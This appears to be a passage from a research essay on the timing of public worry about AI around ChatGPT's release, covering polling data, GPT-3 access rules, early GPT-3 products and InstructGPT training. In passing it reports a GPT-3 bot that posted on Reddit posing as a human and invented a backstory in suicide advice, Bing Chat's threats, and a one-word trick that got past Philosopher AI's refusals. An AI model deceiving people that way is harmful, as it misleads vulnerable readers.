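Swedish opinion pages give a rough idea of how the different worries compared. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Coders counted a risk only if it was part of a piece's main argument. By that rule, 31 pieces were about short-term risks, meaning concrete present problems such as biased face recognition. Another 11 were about long-term risks, meaning those that were hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence. The other 32 had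 no risk in their main argument. Both kinds of warning became more common from January 2023, but most of the increase was in warnings about short-term risk.

The collection has only 11 long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four of them, so a single writer can create an apparent trend. Still, the full argument that AI could cause human extinction appeared in a Swedish newspaper almost a month before GPT-4 was released. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. It argued that systems like ChatGPT were a small step from artificial general intelligence.

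Google searches split much as the news did. A chart in the study by Ryazanov and colleagues shows that searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" rose sharply right after the launch. Searches related to existential risk from AI did not rise quickly until spring 2023, after GPT-4 came out and during a series of public warnings about extinction, and they fell again later in the year. People may search for a danger because they are curious or want reasons to dismiss it, not only because they fear it. But if using ChatGPT had made millions of people fear for humanity in the weeks after its launch, some of them would presumably have looked the subject up before March.

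### General worry

The best-known survey series on general worry about AI comes from Pew, an American research organisation. It asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the first three readings from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which lists them all.

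| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, using "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of AI and giving speech recognition as an example. But the jump came later, between two surveys with the same wording. About two-thirds of the jump was matched by a fall in the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited. The worried share has stayed at about half since then.

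The question is about daily life, so respondents count as concerned whether they hate talking to automated phone lines or expect AI to kill everyone. The jump therefore measures only general worry about AI.

The December reading is better treated as a baseline, taken just before most people had encountered ChatGPT. The chatbot had been out for two weeks, and hardly anyone in the sample can have used it, so the one-point change in worry is weak evidence against ChatGPT as the cause of the later rise. Even if ChatGPT had grown from its first million users to five million by the middle of the month, all of them American adults, they would have made up about 2% of the population. The reading does show that Americans had not become noticeably more worried about AI in general during 2022, despite new image generators and a much-discussed claim by a Google engineer that the company's chatbot LaMDA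 was sentient.

Pew's figures place the rise somewhere between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, a range too wide to rule out any of the candidates. Other polls narrow it a little. Monmouth University polled 805 American adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January 2023, repeating several questions from April 2015. The share who said AI would do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought they would hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. By January 2023, 60% of respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT, yet general worry seems to have been no higher than in 2015. Worry could have fallen after 2015 and jumped back in the two months after ChatGPT's release, but the Pew and World Risk readings show no sign of such a dip.

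Only some attitudes to AI worsened between January and the summer. According to the list that AI Impacts keeps, 36% of Americans in a YouGov poll on 27 January thought that programs that write text were bad for society, and 13% thought they were good for it. On 23 May the figures were 34% and 19%, so if anything, people had warmed slightly to programs like ChatGPT. But in January 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and in a YouGov poll of 5 June, which asked a somewhat different question, 54% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. This fits a rise in general worry during the spring, driven more by what people thought AI would do to the economy than by dislike of chatbots, though two pairs of polls are thin evidence for that.

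Another survey has a longer gap between its two rounds but more direct questions about harm. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 in April and May 2023, in samples that matched the census. They asked whether respondents agreed that "robots/AIs" may be harmful to various groups.

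| AI may be harmful to | November–December 2021 | April–May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

All three increases are too large to put down to chance, but they are small compared with the levels they started from. In late 2021, just as OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, more than two-thirds of Americans already thought that AI might harm future generations. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), the first report on the 2021 answers, found that 57.7% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. It is easy to agree that AI "may be harmful", since that covers everything from a biased loan decision to the end of the world.

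The largest increase was in the share of people who thought AI might harm them personally. I read this as a sign that AI had come closer to their own lives. Fear of a distant catastrophe might have caused a larger increase in the share who thought AI would harm future generations, although that share had less room to rise. The average rating of how well AI thinks analytically also rose, from 62.7 to 67.1 out of 100, while the share who believed that some existing AI was sentient didn't change significantly. People had apparently come to see AI as somewhat more capable, which either using ChatGPT or reading about it could explain.

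### Fear of extinction

Only a few pollsters asked about catastrophe in the same words before and after ChatGPT. In a telephone poll in January 2023, Monmouth University repeated a question from 2015 about how worried people were that intelligent machines might one day endanger humanity's survival. The share who were very or somewhat worried had risen from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. The margin of error in 2023 was 5.7 points, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

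This increase in worry about extinction is the most important single result for dating catastrophic concern. The poll came before Bing Chat, GPT-4 and both open letters, so none of them can explain the increase. But the earlier poll was almost eight years old, so the two polls can't show whether the increase came in the last two months or at some earlier time since 2015. Oddly, people's views on jobs, quality of life and the overall balance of harm and good had hardly changed.

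Monmouth's breakdown of the answers does little to support the hands-on explanation. Worry that AI threatens human existence was about the same among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and people who had heard little or nothing. It was lowest among adults under 35, at 46%, and highest among those aged 55 and over, at 61%. Adults under 35 had also heard the most about AI and were probably the most likely to have tried ChatGPT. This isn't decisive, since young people might have been even less worried without ChatGPT, and each age group in the poll was small. But if ChatGPT had caused a large part of the rise by January, it is surprising that the age group probably most likely to have used it was the least worried.

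British data have a shorter gap between surveys. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a question that asks people to choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction. In 2016, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI. YouGov asked again several times, including in February 2022, before the share rose by 10 points to about 17% in 2023. Nuclear war, at 55%, and climate change, at 38%, remained far ahead. The three-choice limit means the question measures how AI ranks against other dangers. Its results are harder to inflate than those of an agree-or-disagree statement, because a respondent who is mildly uneasy about everything won't necessarily pick AI.

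This is the best evidence that concern about catastrophe rose around the time people generally think it did. But YouGov published the result after the second open letter, of 30 May 2023, so the period since February 2022 includes the releases of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 as well as the letters.

American data from later in 2023 show no further increase. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figures were 18% and 25%. The total had slipped from 46% to 43%, even though ChatGPT had gained users and some famous scientists had warned of extinction in the meantime. Either most of the rise in concern had happened by the beginning of April, or a later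 rise had faded by November.

Monmouth's 55% from January and YouGov's 46% from April aren't comparable because the questions differ too much. Monmouth asked about a threat that might come "eventually", and almost nobody answered that they didn't know. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and 13% were unsure. Comparing two other polls on the list kept by AI Impacts would be even more misleading. In March 2023 the polling company Public First offered Americans six possible answers for the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within 100 years, and the median answer was 1%. Early in June the research group Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Because the methods differed, these results don't show that the fear of extinction grew fifteenfold in eleven weeks.

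Rethink Priorities also asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. It asked the same question in mid-April and in early June, just after the second open letter. In April, 29% worried at least a fair amount, and in June 32% did. Both times, more than two-thirds worried only a little bit or not at all. So people could tell YouGov they were somewhat concerned about the end of the human race and still give it little thought in daily life. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from autumn 2023, only 18% of Britons said they thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came to mind. Half thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

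The change was larger among risk professionals than among the general public. The insurance company AXA asks both groups every year to rank emerging dangers. In AXA (2023), the professionals moved AI and big data from 14th place to 4th, while the public moved AI from 19th to 11th. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, reported that the experts' most common reason for choosing AI was that advanced systems might threaten mankind's existence. The 3,226 experts answered in May and June 2023, according to MarketingProfs' *Biggest emerging global risks according to experts*, while the public warnings were being made. A yearly survey can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. But the gap between the two groups suggests that the fear of extinction spread furthest among people whose job is to read about new dangers.

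### ChatGPT or the spring of 2023?

The table shows how precisely the rise in each repeated measure can be dated. Only a reading taken between ChatGPT's release and later events can show whether the rise began before those events.

| Measure | Source | Last lower reading | First higher reading | Released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles about AI, Germany | bpb | 2022 average | January 2023 | ChatGPT |
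| Danger language in English-language news | Ryazanov and colleagues | June–November 2022 | December 2022–May 2023 | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GPT-4, both letters |
| More concerned than excited, USA | Pew Research Center | Mid-December 2022 | Early August 2023 | Bing Chat, GPT-4, both letters |
| AI may harm people, USA | Anthis and colleagues | November–December 2021 | April–May 2023 | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GPT-4, first letter |
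| Worry about human existence, USA | Monmouth University Poll | April 2015 | Late January 2023 | GPT-3, ChatGPT |
| AI a likely cause of extinction, Britain | YouGov | February 2022 | 2023, published after 30 May | ChatGPT, probably all the rest |

Only attention to AI clearly rose with ChatGPT's release. News coverage and searches for AI had taken off by January 2023, before GPT-4 or the open letter came out. Searches about existential risk did not rise until the spring. General worry probably did not either, since Monmouth's poll at the end of January found little change, although the dates of Pew's surveys are also consistent with a rise that began at Christmas.

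That order fits the view that the warnings mattered more than the chatbot. It also fits the view that GPT-4 did, since GPT-4 came out just before the first letter, and a slower version of the hands-on explanation, in which people used ChatGPT for a few months before they began to worry. Monmouth's 55% is hard to reconcile with any of these accounts. If the fear of extinction really did grow between 2015 and January 2023, at least part of the growth came seven weeks or more before the first open letter, and possibly years before ChatGPT.

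## Who could use GPT-3, and on what terms?

In June 2020, anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 had to fill in a request form and wait for OpenAI's approval. By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). A separate programme for academic researchers also had tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI was admitting very few of them and gave preference to people who studied fairness.

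People without an account could still reach GPT-3 through websites that account holders built. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) reports that the programmer Mckay Wrigley took three hours to make one such site, Learn From Anyone, which simulated conversations with historical figures. *Conversing with Socrates (GPT-3)* is a blog post by someone who had no beta access and whose closest contact with the model was this site, which was by then "temporarily defunct". So hands-on use before ChatGPT depended both on how many people OpenAI let in and on what it let them build for everyone else.

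### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

OpenAI could have let anyone download GPT-3, as it eventually did with GPT-2. It gave three reasons for offering an API instead. The income would help pay for its research. The model was so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except big companies could have used a downloaded copy. And with an API, OpenAI could cut off people who misused the model, which it could not do once they had downloaded it.

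From October 2020 beta users had to pay, and the price depended on the number of tokens, the pieces of words in which a language model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of a word on average. Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) reported that the first 100,000 tokens were free, that 2 million a month cost $100, and that 10 million a month cost $400. Both the user's prompt and the model's reply counted towards the total. The free allowance of roughly 75,000 words was plenty for one person trying out the model, but running a public website on GPT-3 could be very expensive.

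### The review of open-ended applications

An approved developer could experiment privately but had to pass a "production review" before offering an application to other people. OpenAI's reviewers asked who the users would be, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered applications that let people type anything and generate large amounts of any text "especially susceptible to misuse". Developers could make these open-ended applications safer by restricting the topics, filtering the output, limiting its length, or having a person check it.

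ChatGPT comes close to fitting OpenAI's description of an open-ended application. An outside developer who proposed something like it in 2020 or 2021 would have struggled to get it approved. According to company documentation quoted in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI "occasionally" approved chatbots for social conversation if they weren't meant as companions and had "extremely strong controls" on their topics. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complains that the rules changed halfway through a project and the application was no longer allowed.

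A reply in that thread lists the dangers that OpenAI's documentation gave as reasons for the rules. A chatbot might give false medical information, express prejudice, encourage self-harm or violence, or cause physical damage if someone connected it to machinery. A GPT-3 application might have done any of these things at the time, and the list doesn't include people losing control of AI. OpenAI's experience with customers gave it more worries of the same kind. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had expected propaganda, but it stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

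OpenAI kept some form of review until three weeks before it released ChatGPT. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2023) shows that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications.

### Did the rules prevent a public GPT-3 chatbot?

At least two websites gave the general public something like a GPT-3 chatbot in the summer of 2020. One was Philosopher AI, made by Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver. Visitors typed a question or topic and GPT-3 wrote a short reflection on it. The Next Web's *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer* (2020) mostly made fun of the site. It found that Philosopher AI would discuss the meaning of life but refused many sensitive questions, though adding a single word sometimes got an answer.

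Philosopher AI received about 750,000 queries by Ayfer's count, and roughly half got past his content filter. He estimated that the answers had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks, and Synced quoted him as concluding that OpenAI's new prices would cost him at least $4,000 a month. It isn't clear how many people used the site, but if the average visitor sent ten queries, there were 75,000 visitors.

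The other website, Project December, was much closer to ChatGPT in form. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, had been experimenting with GPT-2 when a Twitter follower sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta. He wasn't supposed to have it, according to *The Jessica Simulation*, an article in the *San Francisco Chronicle* (Fagone, 2021). Rohrer built a chat page using the model and opened it to the public that summer. Users could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or create their own by writing a short description and a sample line.

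An account cost $5, because Rohrer had to pay for the computing. He said on the podcast CodeNewbie that OpenAI charged for both the text going into the model and the text coming out, and that he had to resend the earlier conversation with every reply so that the character would remember it. The $5 bought 1,000 credits, enough for about 160 replies from GPT-3, or roughly three cents each. When a character's credits ran out, it "died" and the user couldn't bring it back.

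The best-known user was Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Ontario. In September 2020 he used a few old messages to make a character that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He talked to it through the night and wept, and later credited the conversations with some of the improvement in his mental health. When he posted part of the transcript on Reddit, commenters reacted with "enthusiasm and awe", Fagone reported. Rohrer wrote there that he was "kinda scared of the possibilities", referring to the simulation of dead relatives. One of the dead woman's sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve, and asked what would happen to the mourner if the AI became unavailable.

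Rohrer's reaction is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the hands-on explanation, that knowingly using a capable model always causes alarm. He had spent months talking to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he told Fagone that GPT-3 felt like "the first machine with a soul". He also called it "potentially dangerous", and Fagone's article goes on to mention hate speech, impersonation and people getting lost in a simulated world. But Rohrer told CodeNewbie that it was laughable to suggest Samantha might escape and do anything in the real world. He wanted more people to have the experience because most hadn't noticed that the moment in the science fiction novels had arrived.

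Project December had a character called C41N, an evil AI that thought of people as cockroaches and wanted to destroy them. Rohrer described its menacing lines as a highlight of the site. In February 2023, threatening remarks from Bing Chat, which used the same general kind of technology, made headlines around the world. The reactions probably differed in large part because Rohrer's users had asked for a villain and the users of Microsoft's search engine had not.

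The *Chronicle* story came out in July 2021 and brought Project December its first wide publicity. Some of the coverage was about danger, and Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) reported that the software had produced racist text and condoned terrorism. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to serve the new visitors, and within days the company objected that people could train the bots to be racist or sexual. It told him to add automatic monitoring, among other conditions. Rohrer refused to monitor private conversations, so OpenAI began to cut him off from GPT-3 in September 2021, as described in Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*. He ran Samantha on weaker models for a while, then closed the service.

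The rules therefore stopped a public GPT-3 chatbot just as it was becoming well known. But they don't explain why so few people had heard of the chatbot during the year before, when anyone with $5 could have used it. Cost was a separate obstacle, because a developer who offered unlimited free chats would have faced a bill that grew with every visitor. The developers of Project December and Philosopher AI could not have paid that bill for a million people. OpenAI could pay for ChatGPT's users and did not need anyone's approval.

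### People who read GPT-3 without knowing it

In March 2021, about 300 applications were using GPT-3, and together they produced as much text every day as 45,000 novels, but that volume is a poor measure of how many people knew they were reading GPT-3's output. OpenAI described one application that answered search queries on publishers' and companies' websites, and another that wrote dialogue for Lucy, a virtual-reality character who appeared as a guest at the 2021 Sundance Film Festival.

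For more than a week, people on Reddit argued with GPT-3 and confided in it without knowing it was an AI. Somebody had connected a Reddit account to Philosopher AI, apparently without Ayfer's knowledge, and it posted about once a minute in a forum with 30 million members. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that its most popular post was a story about people who live in elevator shafts. When someone asked for advice from people who had once been suicidal, the bot invented supportive parents and teachers, and its answer got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. The writer Philip Winston then recognised the style. The article warned that AI was getting better at deceiving people, but its concern was fake people online. Because the forum's readers thought a person had written the posts, their lack of alarm isn't evidence against the hands-on explanation.

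### AI Dungeon

More of the public probably used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon than through any other product. In this text adventure, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton released it in December 2019, when it ran on GPT-2, and 100,000 people played it in the first week. He then founded a company, Latitude, to develop it. Fortune (2020) called AI Dungeon a "niche game" in a list of companies testing OpenAI's API.

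In July 2020 Latitude introduced Dragon, a version of AI Dungeon that ran on GPT-3. It cost players $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly. Walton announced it on the AI Dungeon blog, calling it "one of the most powerful AI models in the world" and saying that a story could stay coherent over hundreds of actions. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and author, repeated a test from the previous winter in which she played as a goose. The game was now much better at remembering that she had wings and a beak. Players like Emily Bellavia knew they were using GPT-3 and were delighted with it. Bellavia, who had loved writing as a child, used Dragon to produce a fantasy novel whose title page names GPT-3 as the source of the algorithm.

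Because an API account was hard to get, many people used AI Dungeon to find out how clever GPT-3 was. They typed an opening of their own, such as a question, and judged the model by the reply. On 2 August 2020 Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned them that this first reply came from GPT-2. Latitude, the game's developer, did this to stop people using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. Later replies came from GPT-3, but Latitude had trained it further on text adventures, blocked certain tokens and let it see only the last roughly 1,000 tokens of the story.

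One person replied that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API. If that was typical, a fair number of opinions about GPT-3 in July 2020 were based on an altered version of it, and some people who stopped after the game's first reply were judging GPT-2. This could have made GPT-3 look less capable than it was. It matters less for people who played for months, since the first reply was a tiny part of a long story.

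Nobody seems to have published the number of Dragon subscribers. Publishers Weekly reported in August 2020 that the whole game had more than a million monthly players, including free players. If one in 50 had paid, Dragon would have had about 20,000 subscribers. In spring 2021 OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). A million monthly players would average at least 33,000 a day even if each played only once a month. So either the game had shrunk, or OpenAI's figure was out of date or covered only some players.

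### What AI Dungeon's players were afraid of

In April 2021 the players did become alarmed, but about their privacy. OpenAI had found through a new monitoring system that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children, and it demanded that Latitude stop this. On 26 April Latitude began testing a filter without telling anyone. Players soon noticed that their stories were breaking off, and that an innocent phrase like "8-year-old laptop" could trigger the filter. The next day the company explained what it was doing. Its staff would also read flagged stories, including private ones.

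Utah Business reported that during the revolt the game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 out of 5 to 2.6, and the moderators of one discussion server shut it down temporarily so that they could sleep. Many players accepted a ban on sexual material about children but expected the list of banned subjects to grow. Others had written erotic stories about adults and hated the idea of an employee reading them. Such stories were common. Around the same time a security flaw exposed every story in the game, and a player who analysed 188,000 of them told Wired that 31% contained sexually explicit words.

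The protesters wanted less control over the AI, which people who feared that language models were becoming dangerous would hardly have wanted. A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written over a million words with the game's help, complained that Latitude had ruined a creative playground. Thousands of the protesters joined the discussion server of NovelAI, a planned rival that would run on an open-source model outside OpenAI's supervision. The server went from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days, before there was a product to try.

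AI Dungeon's players may have been calm about AI partly because they met it in a game. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, an essay in the journal *Electronic Book Review*, describes the game's main screen as much like any other game's menu, and its attitude to the technology as enthusiastic and uncritical throughout. A player who meets a wizard with a convincing personality is likely to think about the wizard, while someone who gets a correct answer to a question about their own job may think about what the program could do next. So a supporter of the hands-on explanation can reasonably give AI Dungeon less weight than its number of players would otherwise justify, though the players did spend hundreds of hours finding out how well a machine could write.

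### The year of open sign-up

In November 2021, OpenAI opened sign-up and ended the wait for an account, but it still reviewed applications built with GPT-3 for the public. It also forbade users to generate several kinds of text, including sexual and political content. IT Pro covered the opening under a headline that could have made readers curious, *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*.

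Cost wasn't much of an obstacle for someone who only wanted to try GPT-3. New users received $18 of credit to spend within three months, according to the AI website Towards AI. The most capable model cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, so the credit bought 300,000 tokens, or around 225,000 words of prompts and replies. The Playground took some skill to use, but a teacher or a nurse could still try it.

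The invitation was also open to people who weren't programmers. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that first-hand experience with the latest AI systems was "invaluable for understanding their capabilities and implications" and noted that individuals could now sign up. But this came near the end of a long post about misuse, where few people outside the field would have seen it.

Even people whose job was to follow AI policy could miss the change. A week after ChatGPT's release, Ben Winters, a lawyer at the American privacy organisation EPIC, wrote in *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022) that OpenAI had made its Playground and chat functions available to the general public "last week". The Playground had already been open to the public for a year. Winters had tried GPT-3 himself by then, and his worries were racial bias, instructions for printing a pistol, and a former government official's use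 of GPT-3 to argue against privacy rules.

The table compares the ways people could knowingly use these models before and after ChatGPT's release. The published figures count different things, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

| Way to use the model | Who could use it | Price | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private beta, from June 2020 | Applicants OpenAI approved | From October 2020, 100,000 tokens free, then $100 a month or more | Tens of thousands of developers by March 2021 |
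| Philosopher AI, 2020 | Anyone | Paid for by its developer at first | About 750,000 queries in its early weeks |
| AI Dungeon with Dragon, from July 2020 | Paying players | $10 a month | Over a million monthly players of the whole game |
| Project December, 2020–2021 | Anyone | $5 for about 160 replies | None |
| Open sign-up, from November 2021 | Developers in supported countries, in practice any individual there | $18 of credit, then 6 cents per 1,000 tokens | Tens of thousands of developers at the start |
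| ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022 | Anyone in a supported country | Free | A million users in five days, an estimated 100 million in two months |

OpenAI put its number of developers at "tens of thousands" in both March and November 2021, and there seems to be no total for 2022. If open sign-up brought the number to 100,000, ChatGPT had ten times as many users after five days and about a thousand times as many after two months. Only AI Dungeon, with a million players, had an audience comparable to ChatGPT's in its first week, and most of those players may never have paid for Dragon.

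OpenAI's restrictions on access cannot be the only reason people were calm about GPT-3 in 2020, because they stayed calm for a year after OpenAI opened sign-up. The new users were too few to show up in national polls, but they left little record of alarm elsewhere either.

A defender of the hands-on explanation can answer that it concerns people who use a chatbot, not everyone who is allowed to. Few people outside software knew that they could sign up for GPT-3, and the word "API" would have put off many of those who knew. This is a good answer if the explanation is that alarm depends on widespread use, since GPT-3 never had enough users to test that claim.

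The same answer is a much weaker defence of the claim that any use is enough. Rohrer, Barbeau and the players of AI Dungeon had long, absorbing experiences with GPT-3 and knew it was a machine. They had chosen to try it, but they also noticed what it could do. It moved, impressed and at times disturbed them, and when they got angry, it was with the companies that wanted to restrict it.

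## Did the chat page and the assistant training make the difference?

People who played AI Dungeon or talked to Samantha didn't need to know how to handle GPT-3, because Walton and Rohrer had done that work for them. Anyone who opened the Playground in 2020 had to do it themselves, and it took practice. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had removed most of the need for practice by training its models to respond to requests and putting one of them on a page where people could just talk to it. Most of the public got both changes at once with ChatGPT, but some earlier products had only one of them.

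### Using a model that only continued text

Kevin Lacker got into the GPT-3 beta in 2020 and wondered how close the model was to passing a Turing test, in which a machine must answer questions well enough to be taken for a person. Because GPT-3 was a base model, he couldn't just start asking it questions. As he explains in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he began every session with a sample question about life expectancy in the United States and its answer, marked Q and A. After that, the most likely text to follow a new question was an answer.

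With this prompt, GPT-3 could name the US president in 1955, but it also answered questions that had no answer. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* lists replies such as that the sun has one eye, that a quoit contains three bonks, and that jumping from Hawaii to seventeen takes two rainbows. These are reasonable continuations of a quiz in which every question so far has had a confident answer. Gwern, who had beta access from June 2020, advised users to state in the prompt that the model shouldn't answer nonsense. Someone who tried only Lacker's prompt could fairly conclude that GPT-3 had no common sense, even though Gwern's might have impressed them.

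Gwern called this way of working "prompt programming". The user imagines a document that contains the text they want and types its opening lines. To get a simple summary of a difficult passage, for example, a user could begin by writing that a second grader had asked what the passage meant. Small details of the prompt mattered a lot. Putting commas in long numbers made GPT-3 much better at arithmetic. OpenAI had reported a score below chance on a test of word meanings, and a better prompt raised it above 70%. Gwern compared prompting to teaching tricks to "a superintelligent cat", which sometimes performs perfectly and sometimes does something else instead.

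It was therefore hard to judge GPT-3's abilities by trying it. *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* notes that if the model failed at a task, that proved only that the prompt hadn't worked. The hands-on explanation assumes that people learn how capable AI has become by using it, but in 2020 only patient users learned this. Gwern was one of them, and found that chatting with GPT-3 felt "uncannily like chatting with a human". So the base model could give people that experience, but not everyone who typed in a question got it.

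### The moon landing, twice

When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it only produced more requests. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models do what people want, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was treating the request as text on a random web page and guessing the pattern.

In the example OpenAI published, InstructGPT's reply to the same request began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and went on to say that they sent the pictures home for the rest of us to see. The reply was only one sentence, though the request was for a few, and it left out the rocket. But a child could understand it, and the person asking didn't need to know anything about prompts.

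GPT-3 could very likely have produced something similar. Using Gwern's method, a user might have typed "My six-year-old asked me what the moon landing was, so I told her that" and let the model finish the sentence. OpenAI described its new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The new training used less than 2% as much computing and data as the original training, too little to teach the model many new skills.

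### How assistant training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It picked people who did well on a screening test of judging sensitive or harmful text. At first the contractors had to write requests themselves, because users seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, presumably because they had found that these didn't work. Later, most of the requests came from customers trying an early version of InstructGPT in the Playground.

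The training then had three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, much as it had once trained it to predict web pages. This set had about 13,000 prompts. The model still continued text, but now it had seen many examples in which a helpful answer came after a request.

2. **Rankings.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score.

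3. **Reinforcement learning.** The main model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the main model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No human had to read these answers.

The reward model learned from pairs of answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and for each pair the training tried to make this quantity small:

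loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_better is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, and r_worse is the score of the other one. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first answer's score is higher by 2. The loss is large when the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the contractor liked less.

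In the last step, a model that cares about nothing except the score could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly and that no person would want. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y | x) / π_demo(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_new is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π_demo is the probability that the model from the first step gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely than it was after the demonstrations needs a much better score to offset the penalty. Training for the final version also included some of GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several academic tests.

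### How much better people liked the result

Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with introductory text placed before every request. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best text, and the better attempt became GPT-3's standard prompt. It raised GPT-3's share of wins against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%, which was still far behind InstructGPT, a model that needed no such text.

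The contractors might have favored InstructGPT because it was trained on their own work, so OpenAI also used a second group of raters who had written no demonstrations and ranked nothing for the training. They preferred InstructGPT about as often. GPT-3 did little better in the comparison when the requests were ones that customers had written specifically for it. But the raters were a few dozen paid people working mostly in English, and they were asked which answer was better, not whether either model worried them.

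Assistant training mostly improved how the models responded to requests. In tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was a little less toxic but no less biased, and it still tended to accept a question's false premise. On academic benchmarks it scored about the same as GPT-3 and sometimes slightly worse.

If people become alarmed once a model is good enough, it has to be good enough in ways that ordinary users can see. Assistant training greatly increased the ability those users could see, while hardly changing what experts could do with the model. Progress on benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to when the public would notice.

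### Assistant training without a chat page

By February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, anyone who signed up and typed a question into the Playground got an answer from a tuned model. If plain answers to questions were enough to alarm people, some of that alarm should have appeared during those months.

The news reports on InstructGPT were calm. Axios defined "aligned" AI as AI that is more honest and less toxic. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, a newsletter for the business magazine *Fortune*, Kahn (2022) called the new model safer and more trustworthy. Kahn described AGI as science fiction for now and doubted that it was very close. People who fear losing control of AI use "alignment" for the problem that frightens them most, but this coverage presented it to business readers as a product fault that OpenAI was fixing.

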